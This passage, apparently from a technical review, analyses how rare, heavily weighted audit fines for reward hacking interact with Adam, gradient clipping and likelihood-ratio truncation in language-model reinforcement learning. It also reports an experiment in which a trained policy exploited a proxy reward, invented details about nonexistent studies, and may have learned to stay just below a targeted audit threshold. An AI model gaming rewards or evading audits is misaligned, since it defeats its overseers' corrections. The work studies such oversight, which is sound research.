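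These figures assume that unaudited pushes are identical. In real training they vary, which keeps the divisor from becoming very small between audits. If unaudited pushes had a standard deviation of 30, $v$ would rarely fall far below 900, and at $\beta_2 = 0.95$ a regular cycle would give 3.7 down and slightly less than 3 up. The reversal therefore requires corrections that are much larger than the parameter's gradient noise, which is more likely with very large weights.

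### What momentum changes

Momentum spreads each push over later updates. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, much of the audited push takes effect after the divisor has started to shrink, so it moves the parameter further. In the regular cycle with $\beta_2 = 0.95$, the downward movement rises from 4.5 to 5.8 while the upward movement stays at 10.1. With $\beta_2 = 0.9$, the downward movement nearly doubles, to 6.1, but is still far below 34. With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, momentum makes almost no difference.

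Zhou and colleagues prove that in a regular cycle, momentum never completely removes the disadvantage. The large gradient always has the smallest total effect on all later updates relative to its size. They also show that Adam still moves the right way if $\beta_1$ is close enough to 1, because $m_t$ then approaches the average gradient over a whole cycle. With $\beta_1 = 0.99$ and $\beta_2 = 0.95$, the cycle gives 16.6 down and 10.1 up. This doesn't contradict Reddi and colleagues, whose theorem requires $\beta_1 < \sqrt{\beta_2}$, which is 0.975 here. But a momentum that averages 100 updates would also respond slowly to everything else the model has to learn.

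### Larger batches

Adam uses one gradient per update, so its behavior here depends on the share of updates that contain an audit. With an audit probability of 0.01 per episode, about 15% of updates contain one at 16 episodes per update, and about 47% do at 64. At $\beta_2 = 0.95$ without momentum, the average step points the right way in both cases. With batches of 16, it is about 70% as long as it would be with a constant divisor, and with batches of 64 it is about 95% as long. For the same batches of 64, clipping the gradient at a threshold of 1 reversed the average update.

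Those batches are large enough because every audit in the running example produces a correction. If only audits that catch a hack produce one, and 5% of episodes are hacks, a batch of 64 contains a correction about once every 32 updates. That gap is longer than the roughly 20 updates that Adam averages over with a $\beta_2$ of 0.95.

### Changing the divisor

Reddi and colleagues propose *AMSGrad*, which divides by the square root of the largest $v_t$ so far, so the effective learning rate never rises between large gradients. In the regular cycle with $\beta_2 = 0.95$, the divisor stays at 45, and the parameter moves down by 4.5 and up by 2.2, the same ratio as in plain gradient descent. In their simulation, AMSGrad reached the correct end of the range. It also did better than Adam at training a small image classifier.

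The drawback, as Zhou and colleagues point out, is that one exceptional gradient slows training permanently. A single gradient of 2,000 would raise the divisor in this example to about 450 and make every later step a tenth as long. Ordinary Adam with a decay rate of 0.95 would recover within about 90 updates. This is a realistic risk when audit weights reach several hundred and a few episodes may have large gradients even before weighting.

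Zhou and colleagues instead attribute the problem to the correlation between a gradient and its divisor. Their method, *AdaShift*, computes the divisor from gradients that are at least a few updates old. If batches are independent and the loss does not change, each gradient is independent of its divisor, so without momentum the average step points in the same direction as the average gradient. They report that AdaShift trains about as fast as Adam and generalises about as well.

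For random audits, excluding the current gradient from the divisor removes the bias, but it also removes Adam's limit on step size. Without momentum, no step in ordinary Adam can exceed $1/\sqrt{1-\beta_2}$ learning rates, which is 4.5 at $\beta_2 = 0.95$. With the current gradient excluded, the divisor is close to 1 after a gap of 200 updates, and the next audit moves the parameter by nearly 200 learning rates. About 13% of gaps are at least that long. Over 100 updates, the parameter moves an average of about 65 learning rates down and 32 up. This ratio is correct, but most of the downward movement comes from a few very large steps.

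Zhu and Huang (2026), in *High-probability convergence of adaptive, proximal, and clipped Adam-type methods*, also analyse a divisor built only from past gradients. They assume it stays between fixed upper and lower limits, so their analysis covers neither the self-inflation in Adam nor the divisor's collapse between audits.

### Choosing β2 for the problem

Many developers never adopted these variants, because ordinary Adam works well in practice. *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is compatible with the counterexample. Reddi and colleagues fix $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ and then choose a problem on which Adam fails to converge with those settings, while developers start with a problem and then tune the settings.

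For a dataset divided into $n$ batches, Zhang and colleagues prove that unmodified Adam converges if $\beta_1 < \sqrt{\beta_2}$ and

$$\beta_2 \;\ge\; 1 - O\!\left(\frac{1-\beta_1^{\,n}}{n^5}\right),$$

with a learning rate that falls as $1/\sqrt{k}$. (A 2022 conference version covered data in shuffled order, and the 2026 version adds independent random draws.) If the gradients of individual batches do not all vanish at the solution, Adam only gets close to it, and the remaining distance shrinks as $\beta_2$ approaches 1. They also prove that Adam can diverge when $\beta_2$ is too small, and that the range of settings where this happens grows with $n$.

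Training on fresh episodes has no fixed $n$, but we can estimate a rough equivalent. If one update in 100 contains an audit, a dataset needs at least $n = 100$ batches to represent that rate, and $n^5$ is then ten billion. Ignoring the constant, the theorem would require the divisor to average across ten billion updates, far more than any real run has. Halving the audit probability would multiply this number by 32. Zhang and colleagues describe the threshold as sufficient and do not claim that the fifth power is necessary. In the running example, averaging across about 100 updates is enough to get the direction right, and halving the audit probability only doubles that number. The theorem therefore supports raising $\beta_2$ when audits are rare but does not help in choosing its value.

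Better practical guidance comes from the experiments they collect. For a language model with 1.2 billion parameters, the best $\beta_2$ in pretraining depended on the batch size:

| Batch size | Best $\beta_2$ |
| --- | --- |
| 64 or 128 | 0.999 |
| 256 | 0.995 |
| 512 or 1,024 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 to 16,384 | 0.95 |

GPT-3 and the Llama and DeepSeek models used $\beta_2 = 0.95$, while standard software libraries default to 0.999. The lower value suits pretraining with very large batches. A developer who copies it into reinforcement learning with small batches and rare audits would combine the conditions under which Adam is most likely to move the wrong way. Raising $\beta_2$ to 0.999 is an easy precaution, although *AdamNX* (2025) notes that a very large value makes the divisor adapt more slowly to changes in the gradients. If a policy stops hacking and the corrections disappear, the divisor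 would stay inflated for a thousand updates or more.

### Guarantees under heavy-tailed noise

Until recently, there was little theory on how unmodified Adam behaves when gradient noise has infinite variance. *On the Convergence of Vanilla Adam under Heavy-Tailed Noise and Index Sampling* (Oowada and Iiduka, 2026) proves that Adam can converge in this setting if $\beta_2$ rises towards 1 and $\beta_1$ falls towards 0 during training. Convergence is slower for heavier tails. The infinite-variance result applies only to objectives whose gradients may change more abruptly than the usual smoothness condition allows, and it gives no guarantee when that condition holds exactly.

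They show that heavy tails in the population can enlarge the constants in the bound as the dataset grows, even though the variance of any fixed, finite dataset cannot be infinite.

Pang (2026), in *The Convergence Behavior of Adam under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, studies a version of Adam that divides the whole gradient by a single number, and allows constant $\beta_1 \le \beta_2$. The bound is weak even when the noise has finite variance, since reducing the error by a factor of ten could take about three million times as many updates, compared with about 3,000 times for the best possible method. Pang recovers the better rate by capping the length of each step at a radius known in advance. These are upper bounds, so Adam may do much better on a typical problem.

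A divisor that retains old gradients for a long time can slow training, as Chezhegov, Klyukin and colleagues (2024) show in *Clipping Improves Adam-Norm and AdaGrad-Norm when the Noise Is Heavy-Tailed*. They set $\beta_2 = 1 - 1/T$ for a run of $T$ updates, a standard choice in convergence proofs, and construct a convex problem where only the first gradient is noisy. If that gradient is large, it inflates the divisor and slows progress for the rest of the run. As a result, the number of updates needed to succeed with probability $1-\delta$ grows as a power of $1/\delta$, even when the noise has finite variance, whereas good methods need only a power of $\log(1/\delta)$. Versions that leave the current gradient out of the divisor also fail, because the divisor does not account for a large gradient at the last update, which can ruin the final model.

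Their remedy is to clip the gradient before it enters the momentum or the divisor. They prove that this restores the logarithmic dependence for several Adam-type methods. They also fine-tuned ALBERT, a small language model, 100 times on each of two tasks. Clipping greatly reduced the spread between good and bad runs on the task with heavier-tailed gradients, but made little difference on the other.

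For audits, this remedy reintroduces the bias from clipping, and giving Adam's divisor a longer memory cannot correct a biased average. Clipping before weighting avoids that bias, but the full weight then enters the divisor again.

### Optimizers that use only the sign

*SignSGD* discards the divisor and moves every parameter by the same amount, in the direction given by the sign of its momentum. *Lion* refines this with two momentum settings, and *Muon* applies a similar operation to whole matrices of parameters. In *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026) prove that these methods converge at the best possible rate with respect to the length of the run, even when the noise has infinite variance. They suggest this explains why Lion and Muon have often trained language models faster than AdamW.

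Taking the sign of each single-episode gradient would discard the weight, as normalisation does. The methods that Yu and colleagues analyse average the gradients first, so the size of the weight can still matter, depending on the momentum setting. In the regular cycle of the running example, one audited push keeps the average negative for 29 of the 100 updates at a setting of 0.9 and for 46 at 0.95, so the parameter still moves towards the hack overall. At 0.99, the average stays negative for all 100 updates, and each one moves the parameter away from the hack.

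To account for this, the convergence theorem assumes a momentum average that lengthens with the run. When the variance is finite, the number of updates in the average is proportional to $\sqrt T$ and to the size of the noise. A developer who keeps the momentum setting at 0.9 because it works in ordinary training does not meet that condition.

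## Likelihood-ratio weights in language-model training: truncation and collapse

Most of the evidence so far on large weights comes from calculations and small models. Language models with billions of parameters can add to it because their training already uses importance weights, though for a reason unrelated to audits. The weights correct for the usually slight difference between the policy that generates a response and the policy being trained on it.

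### Where the ratios come from

One program usually generates the responses and another computes the gradients. Even with identical parameters, the two give slightly different token probabilities because they round numbers differently. The gap widens when the trainer takes several steps on one batch, or when training is *asynchronous*, meaning that generation continues without waiting for the newest parameters. If $\mu$ is the policy that wrote response $y$ and $\pi$ is the policy that learns from it, the correcting weight is the ratio of their likelihoods:

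$$w(x,y) = \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})} .$$

This weight averages 1 over responses from $\mu$, as the audit factor $I/p$ does. Weighting by it gives the same average gradient as fresh responses from $\pi$ would.

A developer knows the audit weight $1/p$ in advance, and it stays the same however the policy changes. A likelihood ratio varies from response to response, and the ratios spread out as the policies drift apart. They also multiply along the response. Suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio is independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. The effective sample size, as a fraction of the batch, is then

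$$\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[w^2]} = e^{-T\sigma^2} .$$

For a response of 1,000 tokens, this fraction is 67% at $\sigma = 0.02$, 8% at 0.05 and about 0.005% at 0.1. For the audit factor $I/p$, the same formula gives exactly $p$.

Many systems, like GRPO, weight each token only by its own likelihood ratio rather than by the product of the ratios across tokens. This keeps the weights moderate but biases the gradient.

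Gradient clipping limits the length of the finished gradient, but developers also limit the weights directly. *Truncated importance sampling* replaces $w$ with $\min(w, c)$ for some cap $c$, so a response with a very large weight still counts, but less than it should. *Masked importance sampling* gives such a response a weight of zero.

GRPO also drops a token once its probability has moved too far from its original value, for instance by 20%. This *ratio clipping* applies only to moves in the direction that the token's advantage favours.

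### Collapse when few responses dominate

In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics, using responses up to ten updates old and capping each response's weight at 8. The effective sample size declined and then collapsed, after which the two policies diverged sharply and accuracy fell. The same pattern appeared with a smaller model on school mathematics and on Countdown, a task in which the model must reach a target number by applying basic arithmetic to a few given numbers. All the runs used AdamW with $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and clipped gradients at 1, so these settings did not prevent the collapse.

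In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) quantified the warning level. They trained Qwen3 models on Countdown for 40 steps of plain SGD, with 64 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt. The generating program kept the original parameters throughout, so its responses became steadily more outdated. Each token had its own weight, capped at 2.

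On the model with 1.7 billion parameters, the effective sample size of the token ratios fell below half the batch at step 11. This would have happened at step 14 if the log ratios had been normally distributed, but a few tokens with very large ratios made it happen sooner. Until about step 11, the model differed from one trained on fresh responses about as much as two models trained on fresh responses differ from each other. By step 30, the difference was 152 times as large. Accuracy on test problems ended at 0.5%, compared with 33.4% before training and 57.6% after training on fresh responses.

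Results were better for the other model sizes. With the same weights, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 20.9% for the model with 0.6 billion parameters and from 35.4% to 51.0% in a single run with 8 billion. Training on fresh responses gave 46.5% and 55.3%, respectively. The evidence for a threshold of one half therefore comes from one model size in one short experiment. The threshold also applies only to token ratios. If tokens were independent, a token-level fraction of one half would mean a response-level fraction of about one in a million after 20 tokens.

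Huang and colleagues blame the collapse on noise in the gradient. Li and colleagues blame the bias from truncating the weights, which they say moves the policy, making the next ratios more extreme and the next bias larger. Both explanations fit the data, because widely spread ratios make the gradient noisier and also push more tokens over the cap, where their weights are truncated.

Li and colleagues largely broke this cycle by copying the current parameters to the generating program whenever the effective sample size fell below one half. The final difference from training on fresh responses fell from 115 times the normal variation to 2.6 times, although one of the three runs still collapsed. They then combined the copying with ratio clipping and a correction for rounding differences. Accuracy reached 51.9% with one copy per run, but each step took about twice as long.

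Without the copying, two of three runs of the combined method collapsed, and measurements on the old responses did not predict the collapse. About 90% of the change in those models' output came from tokens that had a probability below 0.001 under the original policy. Weights cannot correct for responses that the generating policy almost never produces, just as they cannot correct for hacks that an audit rule never selects.

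### Setting the step by the effective sample size

Huang and colleagues use the effective sample size to control training as well as to monitor it. With Adam, developers often raise the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size. Huang and colleagues replace the nominal batch size with the effective one:

$$\eta_{\text{eff}} = \eta\,\sqrt{\frac{\rho_{\text{off}}}{\rho_{\text{on}}}} .$$

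Here $\rho_{\text{off}}$ is the effective sample size of the current batch divided by its number of responses, and $\rho_{\text{on}}$ is the same fraction for fresh responses. If $\rho_{\text{off}}$ falls to a quarter of $\rho_{\text{on}}$, the learning rate halves. The method computes these fractions from the untruncated ratios but still caps the weights in the gradient at 8. Even $\rho_{\text{on}}$ can be well below 1. It was 0.55 in a tool-use task with responses of up to 12,288 tokens, presumably because small rounding differences accumulate over long responses.

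The second part of the method is a baseline that minimises the variance of the weighted gradient. For responses with rewards $R_i$, weights $w_i$ and gradient vectors $s_i$, it is

$$b = \frac{\sum_i w_i^2\,\|s_i\|^2\,R_i}{\sum_i w_i^2\,\|s_i\|^2} .$$

A response that dominates the update also dominates the baseline, so its advantage shrinks.

With both parts, asynchronous training roughly matched or exceeded the accuracy of training that waits for fresh responses, at a lower cost:

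| Task | Maximum age of responses, in updates | Accuracy, fresh responses | Accuracy, asynchronous | GPU hours, fresh responses | GPU hours, asynchronous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Countdown | 10 | 38.4% | 41.9% | 143 | 90 |
| Competition mathematics | 10 | 72.0% | 71.6% | 134 | 93 |
| Mathematics with tools | 2 | 26.7% | 27.8% | 420 | 169 |

Most of the saving comes from asynchronous generation itself, while the method keeps training stable. Training remained stable with responses up to 128 updates old. A fixed learning rate one tenth as high also improved stability, but it slowed learning and gave lower final accuracy.

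The method did less well in a test by Li and colleagues, reaching 42.6% in one run with the 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 51.0% for ordinary truncated token weights. That run lasted only 40 steps, which is a disadvantage for a method that works partly by slowing down.

### Truncation can bring collapse forward

Large asynchronous systems such as LlamaRL and AReaL truncate their likelihood-ratio weights to keep training stable. Huang and colleagues compared truncation and masking at caps of 2 and 8, applied to whole-response weights, single-token weights and the geometric mean of the token ratios. Truncating whole-response weights at 8 delayed collapse the longest but did not reliably prevent it. Masking by whole-response weight discarded nearly all responses, leaving almost nothing to learn from.

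In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1,460 mathematics problems it could already solve, so a stable method should eventually reach 100% on them. Each batch had 64 problems with eight responses each, and the trainer took four steps on it. They tested plain policy gradients with token ratios and a version with ratio clipping, each with and without truncating the ratios at 3. All four runs collapsed, and the truncated ones collapsed earlier.

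Qi and colleagues suspect that truncation is biased against rare tokens. If a token's probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001, its ratio is 100, and a cap of 3 removes 97% of its weight, although its probability has changed by less than 0.001. A fall from 0.99 to 0.80 is a much larger change, but its ratio is only 0.81, so the cap doesn't affect it. Training sped up when they removed ratio clipping for tokens with a probability below 0.1, which suggests that updates to rare tokens matter, but they did not test their explanation by truncating rare and common tokens separately.

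The case against truncation is weaker than the early collapses suggest. In their larger experiments, Qi and colleagues capped the weights at 5 for every method, including their own, which trained stably. Their results are also compatible with those of Huang and colleagues, since a higher cap did better in one study and no cap did better in the other.

Qi and colleagues found a more specific cause of collapse by keeping the untruncated weights and blocking only one kind of update. They stopped penalising a token in a failed response once its probability had fallen by at least 0.5 since generation. This stabilised training, although such updates made up at most 0.5% of the total. With a threshold of 0.8, training still collapsed. In this experiment, a few large penalties on tokens that had been likely when generated did more harm than the large weights.

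### When the ratios are dispensable

GRPO uses the importance ratio to weight each token and to decide when clipping stops that token's update. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested these two uses separately in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Countdown for 300 steps with two updates per batch. Setting every weight to 1 while keeping the clipping made almost no difference, but training became unstable when they kept the weights and removed the clipping.

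Removing the weights also did no harm in three variants of GRPO, though not all of them needed clipping. Dr. GRPO, which does not divide advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, ended with a reward of 0.74 in its normal form, 0.71 without weights and 0.73 without clipping. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Dr. GRPO needs clipping less because its updates are smaller.

They also found a collapse that importance weights cannot explain. With one update per batch, every ratio is 1, so the weights have no effect and clipping never applies, yet GRPO still collapsed within 800 steps. A low effective sample size is therefore one of several warning signs, and a run can fail even when the effective sample size is at its maximum.

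Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit*, also set all the ratios to 1 when training Qwen3-4B with GRPO. Final accuracy was similar and training was smoother. They argue that the ratios misdirect learning because every token in a response shares one advantage. In a successful response, a token whose probability has fallen from 0.9 to 0.1 gets a weight of only 1/9 when it most needs reinforcement. But an unbiased estimate requires that low weight, since the current policy rarely produces the token.

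The more important detail in their data is that the average ratio for a response was about 1.0004. A correction that small has little to correct. The experiments of Li and colleagues show what happens when the mismatch is larger:

| Source of the mismatch | Model | Accuracy with truncated ratios | Accuracy without ratios |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low-precision generation | 0.6 billion parameters | 43.2% | 26.4% |
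| Responses from the original policy | 0.6 billion parameters | 20.9% | 0.2% |
| Responses from the original policy | 8 billion parameters | 51.0% | 0.0% |
| Responses up to four updates old | 1.7 billion parameters | 52.9% | 0.0% |

None of these runs used ratio clipping, so they don't show whether clipping could have replaced the weights. Still, they make it hard to defend a general claim that the weights are unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues themselves expect the weights to matter more as responses become more outdated, and they tested only models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The results are consistent with each other if dropping the weights is safe while the ratios stay close to 1 and risky once they move further away.

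### The same remedies with audit weights

When GRPO drops its likelihood ratios, every response keeps its reward, and the bias grows only with the drift between policies. Dropping an audit weight of 100 is less safe, because setting it to 1 removes 99% of the correction's strength and nothing else in the gradient opposes the hack. In the running example, this changes the average push from −1.01 to +0.98, almost exactly what the proxy alone would give.

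Truncation has nearly the same effect as masking. Masking removes every audit correction and leaves an average push of +1. Capping the audit weight at 8 leaves an average push of +0.84, and the push turns negative only when the cap is above about 50.

Scaling the learning rate by the effective sample size can reverse the direction of the average push, even though it leaves the weights unchanged. Suppose each batch has 64 episodes, with weight 1 for unaudited episodes and weight 100 for audited ones. A batch without an audit keeps the full learning rate, while one with a single audit gets about a fifth of it. The average push is then +0.18 instead of −1.01, because the rule slows exactly those batches that contain corrections. The developer knows $p$ in advance and can avoid this by choosing one lower learning rate for all batches.

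The variance-minimising baseline fails differently, by reducing the update to zero when only audited episodes carry weight and a batch contains exactly one audit. The baseline then equals that episode's own reward. With batches of 64 and an audit probability of 0.01, this happens in 34% of batches.

These results are still relevant because they show that large models can fail when a few heavily weighted examples dominate their updates, even with Adam and gradient clipping. Zhang and colleagues stabilised GRPO without ratios by ignoring responses whose average token probability exceeded about 0.86. When they ignored only the successful responses above that threshold and kept penalising the failed ones, training collapsed. A well-learned hack is also a confident response that should be penalised, and an audit multiplies its penalty by 100. Ignoring such responses would protect the run, but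 it would also discard the most important audits.

Ratio clipping is less destructive, because it acts only after a token's probability has moved. A newly caught hack has a ratio of about 1, so its first update goes through in full, with a size that depends on the audit weight and the learning rate. Clipping stops further penalties on the same response once its tokens have become unlikely enough.

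The collapses may be a poor guide to how audited training would fail. A bad step can move the trained policy further from the one that generated the responses, which makes the next likelihood ratios more extreme until fresh responses reset them. Audit weights do not grow after a bad step or reset with fresh responses, so their noise is present from the first batch and does not build up in this way.

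Asynchronous training with audits would need both the likelihood ratio $w$ and the audit weight $1/p$, so each audited response would be weighted by their product, $w/p$. At $p = 0.01$, capping this product at 8 would truncate the weights of almost all audited responses. Capping $w$ before multiplying by $1/p$ avoids this, for the same reason that clipping before weighting does, and leaves only the bias from truncating $w$.

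## Rare severe fines against frequent mild ones: an experiment with a fixed expected penalty

Likelihood ratios only resemble audit weights. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) used a method closer to audit weighting. They audited a random sample of a language model's responses during training and fined those that had exploited the proxy reward. When they audited less often, they raised the fine in proportion.

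Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, predicts that halving the chance of conviction and doubling the fine leaves the number of offences unchanged if offenders care only about their expected income. If they respond more to the chance of conviction than to the fine, they must prefer risk.

A language model in training has no such taste. *Alignment as equilibrium design* notes that the same analogy doesn't require the model to deliberate like Becker's offender. A fine affects the model only through the updates, so if Becker's prediction fails here, the noise in those updates is a plausible cause.

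### How the fine works

The policy was a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters. Its proxy reward came from a small reward model of the same family, and the trusted reward was the average of two larger reward models, so audits needed no human. Wang and colleagues put both rewards on a common scale of standard deviations. They define a response's *rent* $\rho$, meaning the reward it has not earned, as its proxy reward $z_p$ minus its trusted reward $z_g$.

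An unaudited response receives $z_p$. With probability $p$ an audit happens, and the response receives

$$R = z_g - F\cdot\max(0,\ \rho - \tau).$$

The tolerance $\tau$ is the rent that 10% of responses exceeded before reinforcement learning, and $F$ is the fine per unit of rent above $\tau$. Since $pF$ is always 1, the fine is a fixed expected penalty multiplied by an inverse-probability weight, $1/p$, of 50, 20 or 5. The variance this weight adds grows roughly as $1/p$, as in the formula for weighted gradients. Replacing $z_p$ with $z_g$ involves no such weight.

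Each run had 600 steps, with 64 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt. The table treats responses as independent:

| Audit probability | Fine per unit of excess rent | Audits per step | Fines per step, at the start | Steps without a fine, at the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 50 | 10 | 1.0 | 36% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 26 | 2.6 | 8% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 102 | 10 | under 0.01% |

Audits were therefore not rare per update, even at the lowest probability, although fines were scarcer. Over the whole run, an audit probability of 0.02 gives about 6,100 audits and, if a tenth of responses stay above the tolerance, about 600 fines. That total varies randomly by only about 4%, so any harm from noise has to come from individual updates. In the 20,000-episode example, the problem was a shortage of fines over the whole run, with only five hacks caught.

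Wang and colleagues used 150-step pilot runs to choose an expected fine of 1. That fine closed 44% of the gap in rent between no audits and full trusted reward, compared with 17% for a fine of 0.1 and 20% for a fine of 0.3.

### Win rates and exploited reward

Audits feed the trusted reward into training, so that reward is no longer an independent measure of quality. The main outcome was therefore how often two Gemma 4 language models, used as judges, preferred the trained model's response to the starting model's. The judges compared responses to 300 prompts, seeing each pair in both orders.

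| Condition | Judged win rate | Trusted reward | Capture index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No audits | 66.6% | 1.67 | 0.41 |
| $p = 0.02$, fine 50 | 67.2% | 1.72 | 0.20 |
| $p = 0.05$, fine 20 | 70.9% | 1.71 | 0.21 |
| $p = 0.2$, fine 5 | 71.4% | 1.90 | 0.11 |
| $p = 0.05$, no fine | 68.0% | 1.73 | 0.37 |
| Trusted reward on every response | 75.7% | 2.24 | −0.26 |

The win rate rose by 3.9 percentage points, or about 12 of the 300 prompts, for each tenfold increase in audit probability (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5). The slope was nearly the same for each judge alone. Under the rule Wang and colleagues had fixed in advance, this result counts against the hypothesis that penalties with the same expected value deter equally. Rare severe audits did only slightly better than no audits.

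However, 3.7 points of the 4.2-point rise between the lowest and highest probability come between 0.02 and 0.05. The expected fine is the same at each probability, but a run at $p = 0.2$ uses about 61,000 audits, ten times as many as at 0.02. Per thousand audits, the gain over no audits is about 0.1 points at 0.02, 0.28 at 0.05 and 0.08 at 0.2, so a developer with a limited budget would choose 0.05.

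The *capture index* is the share of the gain in proxy reward that the trusted reward does not match:

$$\text{capture index} = 1 - \frac{\Delta z_g}{\Delta z_p}.$$

Rare audits did help on this measure, halving the index from 0.41 to 0.20. The trusted reward hardly changed, which implies that the proxy gain was about a quarter smaller. The fines made the model give up unearned proxy reward, but the judges saw almost no improvement in its responses.

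The index is also the experiment's closest equivalent to Becker's number of offences. It is practically the same at 0.02 and 0.05, so the prediction of equal deterrence holds between those two settings, although the judged quality differs. The index falls further at 0.2, but another quantity also changes at that setting.

The exploitation was fairly mild. Without audits, the trusted reward levelled off instead of falling, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The unaudited policy learned to add formatting that the proxy overvalued, and it invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and companies on 97% of test questions, up from 83%.

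### More audits also mean more trusted reward

A higher audit probability changes the average reward even when the expected fine stays fixed. Averaging over whether the audit happens gives

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = z_p - p\rho - \max(0,\ \rho - \tau).$$

Adding one unit of rent to a response of fixed quality raises the expected reward by $1 - p$ below the tolerance and lowers it by $p$ above the tolerance. At $p = 0.02$ the two effects are +0.98 and −0.02, and at $p = 0.2$ they are +0.80 and −0.20. Frequent audits therefore discourage rent more on average, so the experiment doesn't hold the whole incentive constant.

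To test whether the effect of audits came from deterrence or from the extra trusted reward, Wang and colleagues ran a condition that replaced the proxy with the trusted reward in 5% of responses and imposed no fine. This raised the win rate by only 1.4 points over no audits, and they conclude that deterrence drives most of the effect.

That conclusion is too strong, because the check was run at only one probability and the highest probability has four times as much trusted reward. The conditions with no audits and with full trusted reward also have no fines, which gives three points on a no-fine curve: 66.6% at $p = 0$, 68.0% at 0.05 and 75.7% at 1. A straight line through the first two points reaches 72.2% at $p = 0.2$, which is higher than the runs with fines achieved. A line from the first point to the last reaches only 68.4%. Depending on which line is closer to the true curve, the extra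 trusted reward explains between about 40% and all of the difference between $p = 0.02$ and $p = 0.2$. The steeper line is also based on a gain of only 1.4 points, with a standard error of about 0.6 points.

The step from 0.02 to 0.05 is harder to explain this way. By the same two lines, three percentage points more trusted reward should raise the win rate by less than one point, but it rose by 3.7. This is the best evidence in the experiment that severity itself did harm. It comes from three seeds per condition, and the difference has a standard error of about 1.1 points.

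### The case for noise

Wang and colleagues attribute part of the effect to the variance of the training signal, arguing that a few fined responses dominate each update. Their algorithm, RLOO, sets each response's advantage to its reward minus the mean reward of the other seven responses to the same prompt. They did not divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so nothing at that stage limited how far a fine could lower the advantage. The most negative advantage was −28.7 at $p = 0.02$, −7.5 at $p = 0.2$ and −1.3 without audits.

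Some arithmetic supports this. RLOO advantages within a group sum to zero, so when one response receives −28.7, its seven siblings receive +4.1 on average, whatever their quality. Suppose ordinary advantages have a typical size of 0.5, and the responses' gradient vectors are equally long and point in unrelated directions. The group with the fine, which has eight of the 512 responses, then supplies 88% of the squared length of the batch's gradient. The gradient is about 2.9 times as long as it would be without the fine.

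Large advantages show that the updates were noisy, but not that the noise lowered the win rate. If noise had prevented the model from learning, the runs at $p = 0.02$ should have ended with less trusted reward than those at $p = 0.05$, but the averages were 1.72 and 1.71, respectively. Noise may have damaged the responses in a way that affected the judges' verdicts but not the reward models' scores. This is possible because the judges disagree with the trusted reward on about one pair in seven, but no measurement in the paper supports it.

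The effect of a large advantage also depends on the optimizer. The paper's table of training settings lists a constant learning rate of $2\times10^{-6}$ and no normalisation, but it doesn't list an optimizer or a clipping threshold. The runs used the open-source library verl, which clips gradients to a maximum length of 1 by default, according to its *Config Explanation*. Its guide to training parameters, *训练配置参数与指标说明*, lists Adam with $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$. The runs may have used other values.

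If the experiment used the defaults, two further explanations are possible. One is that clipping weakened the severe fines more than the mild ones. In the example above, if ordinary gradients are already about as long as the threshold, clipping shrinks the whole update to about a third of its size in a step with a severe fine. The average penalty after clipping would then be smaller at $p = 0.02$ than at $p = 0.2$, even though the product of probability and fine is the same. This difference would be a bias, not noise. But the capture index suggests that the severe fines kept much of their effect.

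Adam is less likely to have reversed the average push here than in the running example, because most steps contained a fine and Adam's divisor averages over more updates than the run had. The noisier gradients would mainly have enlarged the divisor and slowed all learning, in which case a longer run might close the gap. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives a similar result for verifier errors, which slow training without changing its end point as long as the verifier remains informative. Its theory doesn't cover rare fines reduced by clipping, though, which are a different sort of noise.

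*Audit Where Hacks Pay* reports that a heavier penalty at a low audit budget suppressed hacking for about 15 steps, after which the hacking returned.

### Targeted audits

Wang and colleagues also tried a deterministic rule, which audited every response that the proxy scored much higher than a second proxy from another model family did. The fine was 20 per unit of excess rent. The win rate was 73.1%, the highest of any partial audit, and the capture index fell to 0.05.

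Under this rule the same response always gets the same reward, so the fines add no randomness. But the rule also changes the expected penalty, because a response it selects gets the full fine of 20, while random audits at $p = 0.05$ would give it an expected fine of 1. The good result may therefore not come from removing noise alone. The rule's lead over those random audits was also uncertain, at 2.3 points with an interval from −1.0 to 5.3.

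Wang and colleagues had set the rule to audit 5% of responses, but the share rose to 8.2% because the two proxies disagreed more as the policy changed. Per thousand audits, the rule was then no better than random auditing. The policy may also have begun to avoid audits. The number of responses just below the threshold was 3.7% higher than a smooth curve would predict, compared with 0.1% under random audits, although the interval for the difference just includes zero.

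### A comparison that would isolate noise

To separate the effect of noise from that of deterrence, a developer has to change the randomness of the fine without changing any response's expected reward. At $p = 0.2$, this takes one extra experimental condition. Auditors still replace the proxy with the trusted reward in every audited response, but they fine only a random tenth of those responses, at 50 per unit of excess rent instead of 5. The share of trusted reward stays at 20% and the expected fine stays at 1 per unit of excess rent, so only the variance changes.

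If the win rate fell from 71.4% to about 67%, noise, including its effects through clipping and Adam, would explain why rare severe fines failed. If the win rate stayed near 71%, the extra trusted reward would be the better explanation. Repeating the pair of runs with a much higher clipping threshold would then show how much of the damage came from clipping bias.

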